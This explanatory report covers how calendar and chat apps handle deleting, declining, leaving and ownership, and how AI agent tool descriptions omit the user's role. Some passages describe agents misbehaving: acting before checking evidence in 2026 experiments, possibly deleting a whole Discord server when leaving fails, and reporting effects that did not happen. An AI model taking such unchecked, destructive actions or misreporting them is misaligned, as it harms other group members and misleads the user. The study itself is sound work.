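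*iOS6 devices erroneously take ownership of meetings*, posted by Microsoft's Exchange team on 23 October 2012, reported that most cases involved users with delegates who opened a meeting request in Outlook and then acted on it in iOS. Engadget's *Exchange calendar oddity in iOS 6 may trigger meeting cancellations* suggested that the fault might affect large meetings, or those where the organizer and the recipient belonged to different organizations. The fault was intermittent, so these conditions were hard to confirm.

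A plausible common factor is that the phone had an incomplete record of the meeting. Someone invited through a mailing list may not appear by name among the guests, and Microsoft later advised users not to act on any alert that lacked the organizer's name, such as "Invitation from someone". If a CalDAV server found that the user was neither organizer nor attendee, it would delete the entry without notifying anyone. The iPhone instead treated the user as the organizer, the role in which a deletion could do the most damage.

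Microsoft hadn't seen the problem when users took no action on their calendars. This fits the reader's account if the takeover happened silently and became visible only when somebody declined. But it doesn't explain why the user who had done nothing for weeks found a meeting cancelled.

### Working around the fault

The Exchange team's suggestions ranged from blocking iOS 6 devices altogether to waiting for Apple to act. Companies could tell staff to leave their calendars alone on the phone, or to use another program such as Outlook on the web. They could block the devices only for people who had delegates or were delegates. They could switch phones to the older mail protocols POP or IMAP, which don't synchronize calendars.

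de Rooij (2012), in *iOS6 issues with Exchange (updated)*, considered that last suggestion no option for a company. De Rooij, an Exchange consultant, also thought that asking people not to touch their calendars was an accident waiting to happen, and that blocking the phones might be the better temporary measure. But Practical 365, a site for Exchange administrators, quoted another consultant, Steve Goodman, who relied on his phone while travelling and expected a block to make administrators unpopular. Goodman had written a script that listed the iOS users in an organization, so that administrators could at least warn the right people.

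A later version of Microsoft's support article still listed blocking iOS 6 as a workaround, but it also offered milder steps. Users could turn off alerts for new invitations, wait for the accept and decline buttons to appear, and decline meetings from Outlook.

### Apple's fault or Microsoft's?

Engadget's reader had spent about two years pressing both companies to fix the problem. Apple said Microsoft's server allowed the change, and Microsoft said Apple had written code to make it after being told not to. The ActiveSync specification supported Microsoft on the narrow point that a phone was not supposed to alter the organizer, but Exchange didn't enforce the specification. The reader concluded that this was Microsoft's bug to fix and a security problem, which Microsoft disputed.

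Paul Robichaux, an Exchange specialist quoted by Practical 365, blamed Apple for a "somewhat cavalier attitude" to checking its ActiveSync software. The University of Oxford blamed both companies, Apple for attempting a forbidden change and Microsoft for accepting it.

Oxford's view holds up best, and a later notice from Microsoft strengthens the case against Exchange. It confirmed a problem in Microsoft's own products that let any ActiveSync program change a meeting's organizer or status in Exchange 2010, which Microsoft fixed in an update. Apple's error started the trouble in 2012, but a check on the server would have stopped the same error from any maker's phone.

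### The fix and its limits

Apple released iOS 6.0.1 on 1 November 2012. CBS News' *Apple Fixes Several Bugs In First Update To iOS 6* reproduced the list of changes, which had one line on the problem: "Fixes a bug affecting Exchange meetings". Microsoft also made changes to its online service and released updates to Exchange 2010 and 2013. It recommended installing the latest version of iOS, because 6.0.1 still had a problem with meeting responses.

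Two weeks after Apple's update, Hobbes4Pres (2012) posted instructions on Apple's forum for reproducing a takeover on iOS 6.0.1. The organizer had to invite a distribution list, a company address that forwards to a group. The meeting then appeared on a recipient's iPhone as already accepted. When the recipient deleted it, the organizer received two cancellation notices for their own meeting, with the recipient named as its owner. Another user saw the same thing, and both found that meetings without a distribution list worked normally. Hobbes4Pres said the company's leaders were affected most, because they were the most likely to have delegates, use iPhones and receive invitations through lists.

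Microsoft's 2015 *Announcing Exchange ActiveSync v16* described a redesign of how phones and servers exchange calendar data, which Microsoft hoped would end problems of this kind between different companies' products. It apparently didn't end all of them, since a later Microsoft support list for Exchange 2016 still included cases of attendees unexpectedly becoming organizers on iOS and Android. One trigger was changing the reminder for a single date in a repeating meeting. Microsoft noted that this didn't change the meeting for all attendees, said it couldn't reduce the effect of the new cases, and referred users to the makers of their phones.

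The people who declined meetings in 2012 gave a clear command that was right for their role. It went wrong because the phone had guessed their role and Exchange had stored the guess as fact. An AI agent, which is also a client of the calendar server, can make the same mistake if it fills in a missing organizer from context, for example by assuming that a meeting with no visible guests belongs to its user. If the organizer is missing, or Dana's phone and computer show different ones, her agent should treat her role as unknown and leave the meeting in place until it finds out.

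## What happens when a member leaves a group, and when its owner does?

WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord all separate leaving a group from ending it, so an ordinary member who picks the leave command removes only herself. This makes group chats less prone to the accident seen in 2012, when a decline could become a cancellation because Exchange had stored the wrong organizer. Problems arise with vaguer requests such as "remove this group", especially when the user is the owner. An owner's departure, unlike a member's, also affects who controls the group, and each app handles that differently.

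### Leaving as an ordinary member

Suppose Dana belongs to the WhatsApp hiking group, which has twelve members and one admin, Omar. If she leaves, the group continues with the other eleven members. ARY News' *How to exit WhatsApp group quietly* explains that WhatsApp notifies only the admins, so no message about her exit appears in the chat. However, WhatsApp adds her profile name and phone number to a list of past members, which anyone still in the group can view for up to 60 days.

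Exiting a group and deleting its chat from the phone used to be two separate steps. Newer versions of the app combine them in a button labelled "Exit and delete for me", according to Beebom Gadgets, a technology site. If Dana only wants some peace, she can stay in the group and mute it, or archive it so that it no longer appears in her main list of chats.

Leaving a WhatsApp group can also remove a member from other groups if the group belongs to a community, which is a collection of related groups. According to WhatsApp, a member who exits one of these groups also exits the community, and a member who exits the community also exits its groups. Read literally, this means that if a school's community contained both the hiking group and a parents' group, leaving the hiking group would also remove Dana from the parents' group. Guiding Tech, a how-to site, however, gives steps for leaving a single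 group while staying in the community. The two descriptions may fit different versions of the app. Either way, an agent can't assume that "leave" on WhatsApp affects only the group Dana named.

### Four ways to get rid of a Telegram group

Telegram publishes TDLib, a software library for building third-party Telegram apps. An agent using TDLib from Dana's account would find three functions that could each be taken to mean "get rid of the hiking group", and one of them has a setting that changes whom it affects.

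The narrowest command is leaveChat, which Telegram's *leaveChat Class Reference* describes as removing the current user from the chat's members. It doesn't work on private conversations between two people.

deleteChatHistory deletes messages. Telegram's *deleteChatHistory Class Reference* lists two settings besides the chat's identifier. One, remove_from_chat_list, takes the chat out of the user's own lists. The other, revoke, deletes the history for all users.

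The broadest removal command, deleteChat, takes only the chat's identifier. According to Telegram's *deleteChat Class Reference*, it deletes the chat and its messages for every member, removes all members from a group, and releases the group's public usernames, which presumably lets someone else claim them.

| Call | Dana's membership | The other members | The messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaveChat | Ends | Stay | Not documented |
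| deleteChatHistory with revoke off | Not documented | Stay | Disappear for Dana |
| deleteChatHistory with revoke on | Not documented | Stay | Disappear for everyone |
| deleteChat | Ends | Telegram removes them | Disappear for everyone |

Telegram doesn't mention membership in its description of deleteChatHistory, so if an agent used it to clear the hiking group from Dana's list, she would probably still be a member, and the chat could reappear when someone next posted.

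If the agent turns on the revoke setting by mistake, the group keeps all its members but loses every route, photo and arrangement they have posted, which has no close equivalent in a calendar. Ending a WhatsApp group has the opposite effect, since former members keep the old messages on their phones but can't send new ones.

A program can find out beforehand which deletions are possible. In TDLib, the record of each chat has two relevant fields, which Telegram defines in terms of messages:

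- can_be_deleted_only_for_self is true if the user can delete the messages for herself while other people continue to see them.
- can_be_deleted_for_all_users is true if the user can delete them for everyone.

When the "only for self" field is true, it means that Dana can delete the chat for herself. Despite the field's name, she may also be able to delete it for everyone. If both fields are true, the agent can choose either kind of deletion. If "only for self" is true and "for all users" is false, the agent can delete the chat for Dana but not for the others. If only "for all users" is true, any deletion affects the whole group, so an agent that just wants to tidy Dana's list should not delete the chat. If both are false, the agent can't delete the chat at all.

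Telegram tells programmers to check these fields before calling either deletion function. Google and Microsoft provide nothing as direct for their delete operations. The TDLib fields don't cover leaving, which has separate consequences for an owner.

### Ending a WhatsApp group

WhatsApp has no command that ends a group with people still in it. If Omar, the sole admin, wants to close the hiking group, he has to go through these steps:

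1. He removes the other eleven members, one at a time.
2. He exits the group.
3. He deletes it.

The step named "delete" matters least to the other members. By the time Omar reaches it, they have already lost their membership, and step 3 changes nothing on their phones. In Beebom Gadgets' instructions, admins finish with the same "Exit and delete for me" button that ordinary members use, and the label is accurate for both. The difference is that the admin removes the other members first. An agent that asks for confirmation only at a command called "delete" would ask Omar too late, after the others had been removed.

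The order of removing members and exiting also matters. If Omar's agent exits first, it can no longer remove anyone, and deleting the group then removes it only from Omar's device. WhatsApp also makes another member the admin, so the group continues even if the agent was trying to end it.

The procedure can also stop partway. If the agent loses its connection after removing five hikers, six remain in the group with Omar, and somebody has to add the five back. According to WhatsApp, nobody can restore a deleted group, so the members would have to start a new one.

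All this makes a person unlikely to end the group by accident, because they would have to tap through eleven removals without noticing. It protects much less against an agent, which can repeat the removal eleven times without effort.

### When the owner leaves

An organizer who deletes a meeting ends it, but an owner who leaves a group usually doesn't. What happens depends on the app, and sometimes on the kind of group within the app:

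| Kind of group | What happens when the owner leaves |
|---|---|
| Discord server | Discord blocks the departure until she hands over ownership |
| Discord group chat | Another member becomes the owner |
| WhatsApp group with one admin | WhatsApp picks another member at random as admin |
| Telegram supergroup or channel | An admin becomes the owner after seven days, if there is a successor |
| The same, with no successor | The group continues without an owner |
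| WhatsApp community | She has to deactivate the community |

Telegram supergroups are built for large memberships, unlike basic groups. Channels are for broadcasting to subscribers.

### Discord: no exit before a handover

A Discord server is a community with its own text and voice channels. wikiHow's *We answer your questions about leaving Discord servers* explains that a server's owner must transfer ownership before leaving. For Dana, this would go as follows:

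1. She tries to leave the server she owns, and can't.
2. She chooses another member and transfers the server to that person.
3. She leaves as any other member would.

wikiHow is a weaker source than Discord itself, but Discord treats people who delete their accounts in a similar way. The account waits for 15 days before the deletion becomes permanent, and Discord says that any server the person owned will continue with a different owner "you elect".

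The block ensures that nobody inherits a server by accident. But if Dana tells an agent to "get me out of this server" and leaving fails, the agent may be tempted to delete the server instead. That would do what she asked in a narrow sense, but every other member would lose the server too.

A program may not be able to carry out the handover either. Discord records each server's owner in a field called owner_id, which a program can read. But the call that changes a server's settings has no parameter for the owner, so it can't transfer the server. Dana would have to transfer the server herself in the app, or let an agent operate the app's screen.

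### WhatsApp and Telegram: a successor takes over

If Omar leaves the hiking group while he is its only admin, WhatsApp automatically makes a randomly chosen remaining member the new admin. That person may have joined only yesterday, but can now remove everyone else. If Omar rejoins, he is an ordinary member and has to ask the new admin to promote him.

Telegram introduced a slower and more predictable system in February 2026. According to Telegram's *Android Redesign, Group Ownership Transfer, Gift Crafting, Colored Bot Buttons* (2026), ownership passes to one of the group's admins a week after the owner leaves, and a confirmation window lets a departing owner choose the successor at once. Suppose the hiking group is a Telegram supergroup that Dana owns, with Omar and Lena as admins, and that she doesn't choose anyone:

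1. Before she leaves, her app can ask Telegram who would take over. Telegram's *messages.getFutureChatCreatorAfterLeave* describes this lookup, which only an owner can use. Suppose the answer is Omar.
2. She leaves. The chat shows a notice that the owner has left, and the notice carries Omar's identifier as the next owner.
3. For seven days the transfer is pending. If Dana returns in that time, it doesn't go ahead.
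4. After seven days Omar becomes the owner. Telegram's *messageActionChangeCreator* specifies that the notice of the change comes from the old owner's account, so the group sees an announcement from Dana a week after she left.

Leaving by mistake is therefore easier to undo on Telegram. If Dana's agent misunderstood her and left the group, she would have a week to notice and go back. On WhatsApp, she would lose control of the group and get it back only if a randomly chosen member agreed to return it.

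However, the confirmation window is part of the app. An agent that calls leaveChat directly doesn't see it, and the call doesn't identify a successor, so the agent has to do the lookup in step 1 without being prompted. If Dana wanted Lena to take over, the agent would also need Dana's password, because Telegram's *messages.editChatCreator*, the method for transferring ownership, requires the owner's account password as well as the new owner's name.

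The rules for basic groups are less clear. Telegram's *getChatOwnerAfterLeaving Class Reference*, which documents TDLib's version of the lookup, says that the successor in a basic group takes over immediately, without the week of grace. The same entry limits the lookup to supergroups and channels, while Telegram's description of the underlying call includes basic groups. An agent may therefore be unable to find out who would inherit a basic group.

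Older information about Telegram describes a different rule. According to a *FAQ* posted on Telegram in 2024, chat owners kept their rights after leaving and rejoining. If a language model learned Telegram's rules from text of that period, its answer to Dana would be that she can return as owner at any time, which would be wrong after the first week.

Telegram's *channels.leaveChannel* still lists an error for creators who try to leave. But the February 2026 announcement and the calls that go with it are consistent with each other, so the error is probably left over from an earlier rule or covers a case that Telegram doesn't explain.

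### Groups that nobody owns

A Telegram group's owner can also leave without a successor. The notice that an owner has left includes the next owner's identifier, which is 0 "if none", according to Telegram's *messageChatOwnerLeft Class Reference*. Since successors come from among the admins, the obvious case is a group where Dana was the only admin. If she leaves, the notice gives a 0, and a week later the members are still chatting in a group without an owner. According to the 2024 *FAQ*, only an owner could delete a Telegram group, so unless Dana returns, there may be nobody left who can delete it.

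A group can also lose its owner when the owner deletes their account. On Telegram, ownership may then pass to an admin within a few months, or never, according to *What to do if a Group or Channel is Left* from Telegram Info, an independent news site about the app. Members can't influence the decision or find out when it will come.

In Discord's group chats, which are separate from its servers, what happens to ownership depends on whether the owner leaves the chat or deletes their account. In *Group DMs Owned by Deleted Account*, a post on Discord's support forum, a user says that another member becomes the owner when the owner leaves. If the owner deletes their account instead, the deleted account keeps the ownership and nobody can claim it. Another user replied that "loads" of their group chats were in this state. These are two users' reports, and Discord may have changed the behaviour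 since. If they are right, an owner who plans to delete their account can pass on ownership by leaving their group chats first.

A group without an owner resembles Omar's meetings, which stay on everyone's calendar with no organizer after an administrator deletes his account. The group is less harmful because people can still talk in it and leave one by one.

### When the group has to end

A WhatsApp community is the one case here in which an owner's departure may end the shared thing. Guiding Tech tells a community's creator or admin to deactivate the community in order to leave it. If Dana created the school's community and now wants out, she would:

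1. open the community she created;
2. deactivate it, which ends it for everyone;
3. find herself out of it, along with everyone else.

The creator of a WhatsApp community uses the same button to leave it as to close it down, much like a calendar organizer who has only a delete command. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one line in a how-to article, and WhatsApp may since have given creators a way to hand a community over. Still, an agent that had learned from ordinary WhatsApp groups that leaving is the milder option could close a community by mistake.

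### The calls themselves

Programs that work with Telegram or Discord can use the following calls. Fluxer is a separate chat service with an interface much like Discord's, and both use the word "guild" for a server:

```
Telegram   leave     channels.leaveChannel(channel)
           delete    channels.deleteChannel(channel)

Discord    leave     DELETE /users/@me/guilds/{guild.id}

Fluxer     leave     DELETE /users/@me/guilds/{guild_id}
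           delete    POST   /guilds/{guild_id}/delete
```

Telegram's two calls take the same single argument, the group, and differ only in name. Telegram has a similar deletion call for basic groups, *messages.deleteChat*.

In Discord's API, a user leaves a server with an HTTP DELETE request, the same command that removes an event from a CalDAV calendar. The request's address points to an entry in the user's own list of servers, so it deletes only the user's membership. Fluxer's *Leave guild* page shows a call of the same form, but its *Delete guild* call uses POST, the ordinary command for submitting data. A safety filter that held back every DELETE and let every POST through would stop Dana from leaving a Fluxer server but allow her agent to delete one.

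Discord seems to have withdrawn its call for deleting a server. An older version of Discordeno, an unofficial library for Discord, had a function that permanently deleted a server and worked only for the owner. By June 2026, Discord listed no such call next to the one for changing a server's settings. The deletion call returned the same empty reply, code 204, that Discord gives for leaving a server, so a program couldn't have told from the reply whether it had deleted the server or left it.

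The "@me" in these addresses means whichever account is signed in, as does "current user" in TDLib. This matters when an agent has its own account. Telegram lets bots, which are accounts run by software, use the leave call. If Dana's agent is a bot in the hiking group and makes that call, the bot leaves and Dana stays. In a group, unlike in a calendar, the effect depends on the role of the account that makes the call.

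Bots can't delete a Telegram group. Telegram's *channels.deleteChannel* restricts that call to ordinary user accounts, so the danger comes from an agent signed in as Dana. The same reference lists an error for callers who aren't admins, which could suggest that any admin may delete a group, but the 2024 *FAQ* lists deletion among the owner's exclusive rights. An agent doesn't need to work out which admins can delete a group, because it can check the field can_be_deleted_for_all_users to see whether Dana's account can.

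### What protects a group from deletion

Telegram has added protections mainly for large groups. Its reference for the deletion call still lists an error for groups with more than 1,000 members, and owners of such groups once had to ask Telegram's support staff to delete them. Telegram Info's *Delete Large Telegram Channels and Groups Without Contacting Support* reports that owners can now do it in the app if they have been signed in for several days and their account password is also several days old. The app then asks for several clicks and shows a five-second countdown during which the owner can still cancel.

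These waiting periods look like a defence against thieves, since they would block somebody who has just broken into an account. They wouldn't stop an agent that has been signed in as Dana for a month. The five-second countdown is closer to what she needs, but it only helps if she is looking at the screen at the time.

On Telegram, Dana needs a password to give the hiking group to Omar but not to delete it, because the deletion call for smaller groups doesn't take one. This makes some sense as a protection against theft, because a stolen group is valuable to the thief and a deleted one isn't. But to protect against an agent's mistakes, deletion should require more proof than transfer, since Omar could give the group back. Fluxer requires the owner to verify her identity again before any deletion. That would stop an agent without her credentials and give Dana a chance to ask what the agent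 was doing.

### Where the ambiguity comes in

When a calendar has a single delete command, the software determines its effect, but group software has distinct commands, so someone has to choose between them. A person chooses by reading the buttons. An agent has to choose based on a phrase like "remove this group", which could mean leaving, clearing the chat from a list, wiping the messages or ending the group for everyone. The closest match by name is "delete", and on Telegram deleteChat has the largest effect of these.

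If Dana is an ordinary member, the app blocks most mistakes of this kind. It won't let her delete the group, and her agent can then try a less drastic action. If she is the owner, the app allows nearly every action, so her agent's mistakes usually take effect.

Leaving is easier for a group's owner than for a calendar event's organizer. The owner of a Telegram group who is tired of hiking can leave, and the others can carry on under Omar. But Dana may say "leave the hiking group" believing that it will dissolve without her, perhaps because she no longer wants her name attached to the walks. On WhatsApp, the group would continue with the same name, the same eleven people and a new admin she didn't choose.

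## What do the tools given to AI agents say about role?

When Dana asks her agent to get rid of a meeting, the agent chooses an operation largely from its tools' descriptions. Google explains in its help pages how deletion differs for organizers and attendees, and Microsoft explains part of this in the Graph documentation. But an agent usually sees only a tool's name, a sentence or two about it, and its parameters. Most descriptions of calendar tools leave out the user's role, and some give the organizer's case as though it applied to everyone.

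### How a description reaches the model

To offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a service or a volunteer runs an MCP server, a program that stands between the AI application and something like Google Calendar. Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026) announced in May that developers could try its own server for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat. With the budget meeting, the exchange would go like this:

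1. Dana's AI application connects to Google's calendar server and sends a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns the name, description and parameters of each tool.
3. The application gives this text to the model along with Dana's request.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, and the application sends a `tools/call` request.
5. The server carries out the call. According to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, agents have the same permissions as the user.

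None of these steps requires looking up the organizer. If the description doesn't indicate that the organizer matters, the model must have already learned this or check unprompted.

### Google's advice about cancelling

Google documented its calendar tools for agents in April 2026. The tool descriptions no longer appear on the English page, but they remain in Japanese and Chinese translations of Google's *MCP Reference*. For delete_event, Google gave one sample request, to delete the event with the ID event123, and told the model to use respond_to_event for cancelling or declining. The sample requests for respond_to_event included one to decline a meeting with Jane and another to "cancel my next meeting".

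This is good advice if Dana is an attendee. She can't call the meeting off, so an agent she asks to "cancel" it can only decline for her, using respond_to_event.

If Dana is the organizer, following the advice can leave the meeting on everyone else's calendar. The tool sets one person's response to an invitation, and Google's event records allow only four responses: needsAction, declined, tentative and accepted. None of them cancels a meeting. An agent that followed the advice would probably mark Dana as declined, and the other six would turn up to a meeting she wanted to cancel. If she had left herself off the guest list, there would be no response to change, and Google didn't explain what the tool would do then.

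The result depends on Dana's choice of word as well as her role:

| Dana's request | Tool that Google's text pointed to | If she is an attendee | If she is the organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my next meeting" | respond_to_event | She declines | She declines, and the meeting goes ahead |
| "Delete my next meeting" | delete_event | Her copy disappears and she declines | The meeting ends for everyone |

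For an organizer, the effects are nearly the reverse of what the words suggest. "Cancel" usually means calling a meeting off, but it has the smaller effect, while "delete", which could easily mean tidying her own calendar, ends the meeting for six other people. In the Traditional Chinese version, where the code samples are still in English, a comment describes the deletion as happening "on the user's primary calendar" and doesn't mention guests.

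Google's choice has some merit. In a meeting of seven people, six are attendees, so the advice suits most people who might ask an agent about it. When it fails, nobody loses a meeting they needed. But organizers are probably more likely than attendees to say "cancel my meeting", because they are the ones who can cancel it. Google's help for Gemini users lists nearly the same sentence under the heading for cancelling events, while the agent documentation treated such a request as a reply to an invitation.

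### What Google changed

By December 2026, the English *MCP Reference* had replaced the descriptions with instructions to get them from the server with `tools/list`. Google now has a separate page for each tool, with shorter descriptions. The *MCP Tools Reference* describes get_event as "Returns a single event on the given calendar" and update_event as "Updates an event on the given calendar". In April, both tools also had sample requests.

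Google still lists delete_event and respond_to_event among the server's nine tools. If it shortened their descriptions in the same way, the model no longer gets the advice about cancelling, which was wrong for organizers but right for attendees. It would then have to choose between the tools by the words "delete" and "respond". A `tools/list` request to the live server would show the current descriptions.

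Google still gives models detailed guidance, much of it in the parameter descriptions. For update_event, it uses about 60 words to explain how to fill in the start time, including when to leave out the time zone. It sets no condition about the organizer for this tool, although an update emails all attendees by default.

The server's data already includes the information the delete tool needs. The record that get_event returns has an organizer field with a value called "self", which is true when the organizer is the calendar that holds this copy of the event. But the description of get_event doesn't connect that value with deletion.

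Google's server also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on descriptions. It can pause before sensitive actions, including "modifying shared calendar events", and send the user a form to approve. This check happens during the call, when the server can identify the event the agent has chosen, so it could in principle take Dana's role into account. But "shared" is too broad a condition for that, since the budget meeting is shared whether she runs it or attends it.

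### What Microsoft leaves out

Work IQ is Microsoft's family of MCP servers. Microsoft's *Work IQ Calendar reference (preview)* includes tools with the same names as the Graph operations, but their descriptions lack the conditions that Microsoft gives to programmers:

| Tool | Description for agents | What the Graph documentation adds |
|---|---|---|
| deleteEvent | "Delete an event from a specified user's calendar." | On the organizer's calendar, this sends attendees a cancellation |
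| cancelEvent | "Cancel an event in a specified user's calendar and notify attendees." | Only the organizer can do this |
| declineEvent | "Decline the specified event invitation in a user's calendar." | The organizer can prevent attendees from proposing another time |

The missing condition on cancelEvent does little harm if Work IQ passes the call on to Graph, as the tools' full names suggest. An attendee's call should then fail with an error.

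The gap in deleteEvent's description is more serious because cancelEvent's description does mention notifying attendees. A careful reader comparing the two would conclude that deleteEvent clears an entry without notifying anyone. If Dana organizes the meeting, that conclusion leads her agent to send six cancellations.

Microsoft's updateEvent tool offers another way to cancel a meeting. The instruction for its isCancelled parameter is "Set to true to cancel", with no mention of who may do so. In the list of the server's features, Microsoft writes of accepting, declining and cancelling "invitations", using the same noun for what an organizer cancels and what an attendee accepts or declines.

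Each tool accepts an optional userId, so an agent with the right access can work in someone else's calendar. Like Google's calendar identifier, the userId would determine which of the two budget-meeting entries Lena's agent deletes. Microsoft describes the parameter only as "User ID or userPrincipalName" (an account's sign-in name).

A June 2026 version of the reference has the same wording. In it, Microsoft warns that the names and parameters of these preview tools may still change.

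### LangChain and the community servers

LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, describes its tool for deleting Google Calendar events to the model only as "Use this tool to delete an event." Google's description of the underlying operation is just as short. Only a parameter for sending updates to attendees indicates that other people are involved. After a successful call, the tool returns "Event deleted", even if it only declined an invitation. Gemini CLI Extensions, which documents an add-on for Google's command-line assistant, is no more informative: "Deletes an event from a calendar."

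Some developers warn the model but describe only what happens when the organizer deletes an event. MCPBundles offers a tool that deletes a Google Calendar event, with the caution that "all attendees will see it as cancelled". This is false if Dana is an attendee, and it could mislead her agent. The agent might refuse a harmless request to remove Omar's meeting from her calendar. Or, if she wants the meeting called off, it might delete her copy and report that everyone now sees a cancellation.

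MintMCP's server for Google Calendar has a similar description, which states that attendees will receive cancellation notices. Glama, which lists the server in its directory and grades tool descriptions, gave this one full marks for completeness and four out of five for disclosing behaviour. The only omissions it noted under behaviour were limits on how often a program can call the tool and the authorization the tool requires. A developer who relied on the grade would have no reason to add what the tool does when the user is an attendee.

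MintMCP did better with the response tool it added later, because a model can learn from the description what the tool will affect before using it. According to the description, the tool affects "the current user only" and preserves every other attendee's response. The description also includes a warning against using the update tool to decline, because that tool replaces the whole guest list and erases the responses people have already given.

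Softeria's community server for Microsoft 365 includes the organizer rule. According to Glama's *cancel-calendar-event*, the description limits the cancel tool to organizers, quotes the error an attendee would get, and directs attendees to the decline tool. If Dana's agent had this server and knew that Omar was the organizer, it could choose the right tool on the first attempt.

Even this description is misleading about deletion. It recommends the cancel tool over the delete tool "when you want attendees to see 'Canceled' in their calendar". An agent might infer that an organizer who deletes a meeting sends no cancellation, but Graph sends one whether the organizer cancels or deletes the meeting.

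Little Bear Apps' *How to Manage Event Responses* describes a single Outlook tool with several actions, including one to "cancel meetings you organised". The words "you organised" give the model a condition for using that action. The separate action for deleting events "from your calendar" has no such condition.

### One hint for every call

MCP also lets a server attach annotations to a tool, which are labels for the application to read. Four of them are yes-or-no hints, and Google's tool pages define them:

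- readOnlyHint is true if the tool doesn't change anything.
- destructiveHint is true if the tool can perform destructive actions, and false if it can only add things. If the server doesn't set it, it counts as true.
- idempotentHint is true if repeating a call with the same values has no further effect.
- openWorldHint is true if the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does.

An application can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. According to Google, most applications treat them as untrusted, presumably because whoever writes the server also writes the hints.

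The correct value of destructiveHint for a calendar's delete tool is true, because the hint is defined by whether a tool can be destructive, and this one can be when an organizer uses it. The hint is therefore useful as a general warning, and a server that set it to false would leave organizers unprotected.

The hint can't distinguish Dana's two cases, however. The server sends it with the list of tools, before the model has chosen an event, and its value is the same for every call. An application that relied on it would interrupt Dana the same way whether she was dropping an invitation or cancelling a meeting for seven people. After enough prompts about harmless deletions, she might approve a harmful deletion without reading the prompt. Sending each user a personal list of tools wouldn't solve this either, because Dana organizes some of the meetings in her calendar and attends others.

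A single mark on an operation can cover calls with different effects. In an example outside calendars, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents an operation that deletes a tool from a customer's own agents. If the parameter "force" is false, the deletion fails when any agent still refers to the tool. If "force" is true, the service removes those references and deletes the tool anyway. Google Cloud uses one mark, "destructive", for the operation under both settings.

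Developers also apply the definition loosely. MintMCP sets destructiveHint to false for its response tool, which strictly means that the tool only adds things. But if Dana accepts an invitation and then declines it, the tool replaces her earlier answer. Most people would still call that harmless, and MintMCP seems to have used "false" to mean roughly "harmless". None of the four hints gives the number of people a call affects, so an application can't use them to determine that a decline leaves the meeting in place for the other six.

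### Writing the rule as a conditional effect

Researchers who build planning programs, which work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, have a notation for actions like this. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, an action has a precondition and a list of effects. The precondition must be true or the action can't take place. An effect can have a condition of its own, introduced by "when", and then it happens only if that condition was true just before the action. Deleting a Google Calendar event could look like this:

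```
(:action delete-event
  :parameters   (?event ?calendar)
  :precondition (on ?event ?calendar)
  :effect (and
    (not (on ?event ?calendar))

    (when (organizer ?calendar ?event)
          (cancelled-for-all ?event))

    (when (and (attendee ?calendar ?event)
               (not (organizer ?calendar ?event)))
          (declined ?calendar ?event))))
```

The first effect, removing the event from the calendar where the agent deletes it, always occurs. The second cancels the meeting for everyone if that calendar is the organizer's. The third declines the meeting if the calendar belongs to an attendee other than the organizer. The organizer is excluded because she may be on the guest list of her own meeting, as Dana may be. Only the first effect applies to a dentist's appointment with no guests, because neither condition is met.

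The conditions refer to the calendar, not the person giving the command. Lena's agent would therefore get the right answer for both her own calendar and Omar's, and so would Susan's agent if it deleted the trip to Hawaii from the team calendar.

Microsoft's cancel operation needs a different form, because an attendee's call has no effect except an error:

```
(:action cancel-event
  :parameters   (?event ?calendar)
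  :precondition (organizer ?calendar ?event)
  :effect       (cancelled-for-all ?event))
```

Some community servers, including Softeria's, already state preconditions in their tool descriptions. Glama's *respond calendar event* shows another example, in which the caller must be on the event's attendee list. Developers can discover preconditions more easily than conditional effects, because a service usually enforces a precondition with an error message, while a conditional effect produces no error. The delete call succeeds in both roles, so a developer who tests it only on meetings they organize may never see the other outcome. This could be why MCPBundles and MintMCP describe only one.

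A model doesn't need the formal notation, since ordinary English can carry the same conditions:

> Removes an event from the given calendar. If that calendar is the organizer's, this cancels the event for everyone invited. If it is an attendee's, this declines for that attendee only, and the event goes ahead.

These three sentences are shorter than Google's instructions for a start time, so length is a poor reason to leave them out. The usual objection to longer descriptions is cost, because the application pays for the length of what it sends to the model. Experiments would have to test whether models act on such a statement.

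To write its own version, Microsoft would first have to settle whether an attendee's deletion notifies the organizer, which the Graph documentation leaves open.

Descriptions of group tools also need to state effects that depend on the user's role, even though leaving and deleting a group are separate commands. For a WhatsApp tool, the description "Leaves the group" would be accurate for eleven of the twelve hikers. For Omar, the only admin, it would omit that WhatsApp makes a random member the new admin when he leaves.

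## Do AI agents check the situation before they act?

Most tool descriptions leave out the user's role, so Dana's agent would have to look up the organizer without being told to. In experiments from 2026, agents often made a change before checking the facts it depended on, though they usually acted correctly once they had checked. No published experiment appears to have kept the request the same and changed only the user's role in the meeting or group. The evidence comes from related tasks such as refunds, flight bookings and bank accounts.

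### How often agents act too early

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents 656 tasks in six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. Calendars were not one of the areas. The researchers tested two American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and three Chinese ones, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in two harnesses (the software that carries out a model's tool calls), for ten setups in total.

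In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate and that the rules allow a refund. Reading the record of a different charge doesn't count, even if the amount is the same. By that standard, an agent that knew Dana organizes Tuesday's budget meeting would still have to check whether she organizes Thursday's.

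In 131 of the tasks, the right outcome was a single action. When agents acted, they did so before they had the required evidence in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the setup. When they had the evidence first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten setups and 83% of the time in the tenth. Their main weakness was therefore failing to gather evidence before acting, and they had much less trouble using the evidence they found.

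The same models did far better when they only had to judge an action. For three setups, Lin and colleagues presented the single-action cases as both judging and acting tasks. The models were right at least 95% of the time when they read about a proposed action and chose whether to allow, block or defer it, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act themselves. An agent that can correctly explain what happens when an organizer deletes a meeting may still delete one without checking who organizes it.

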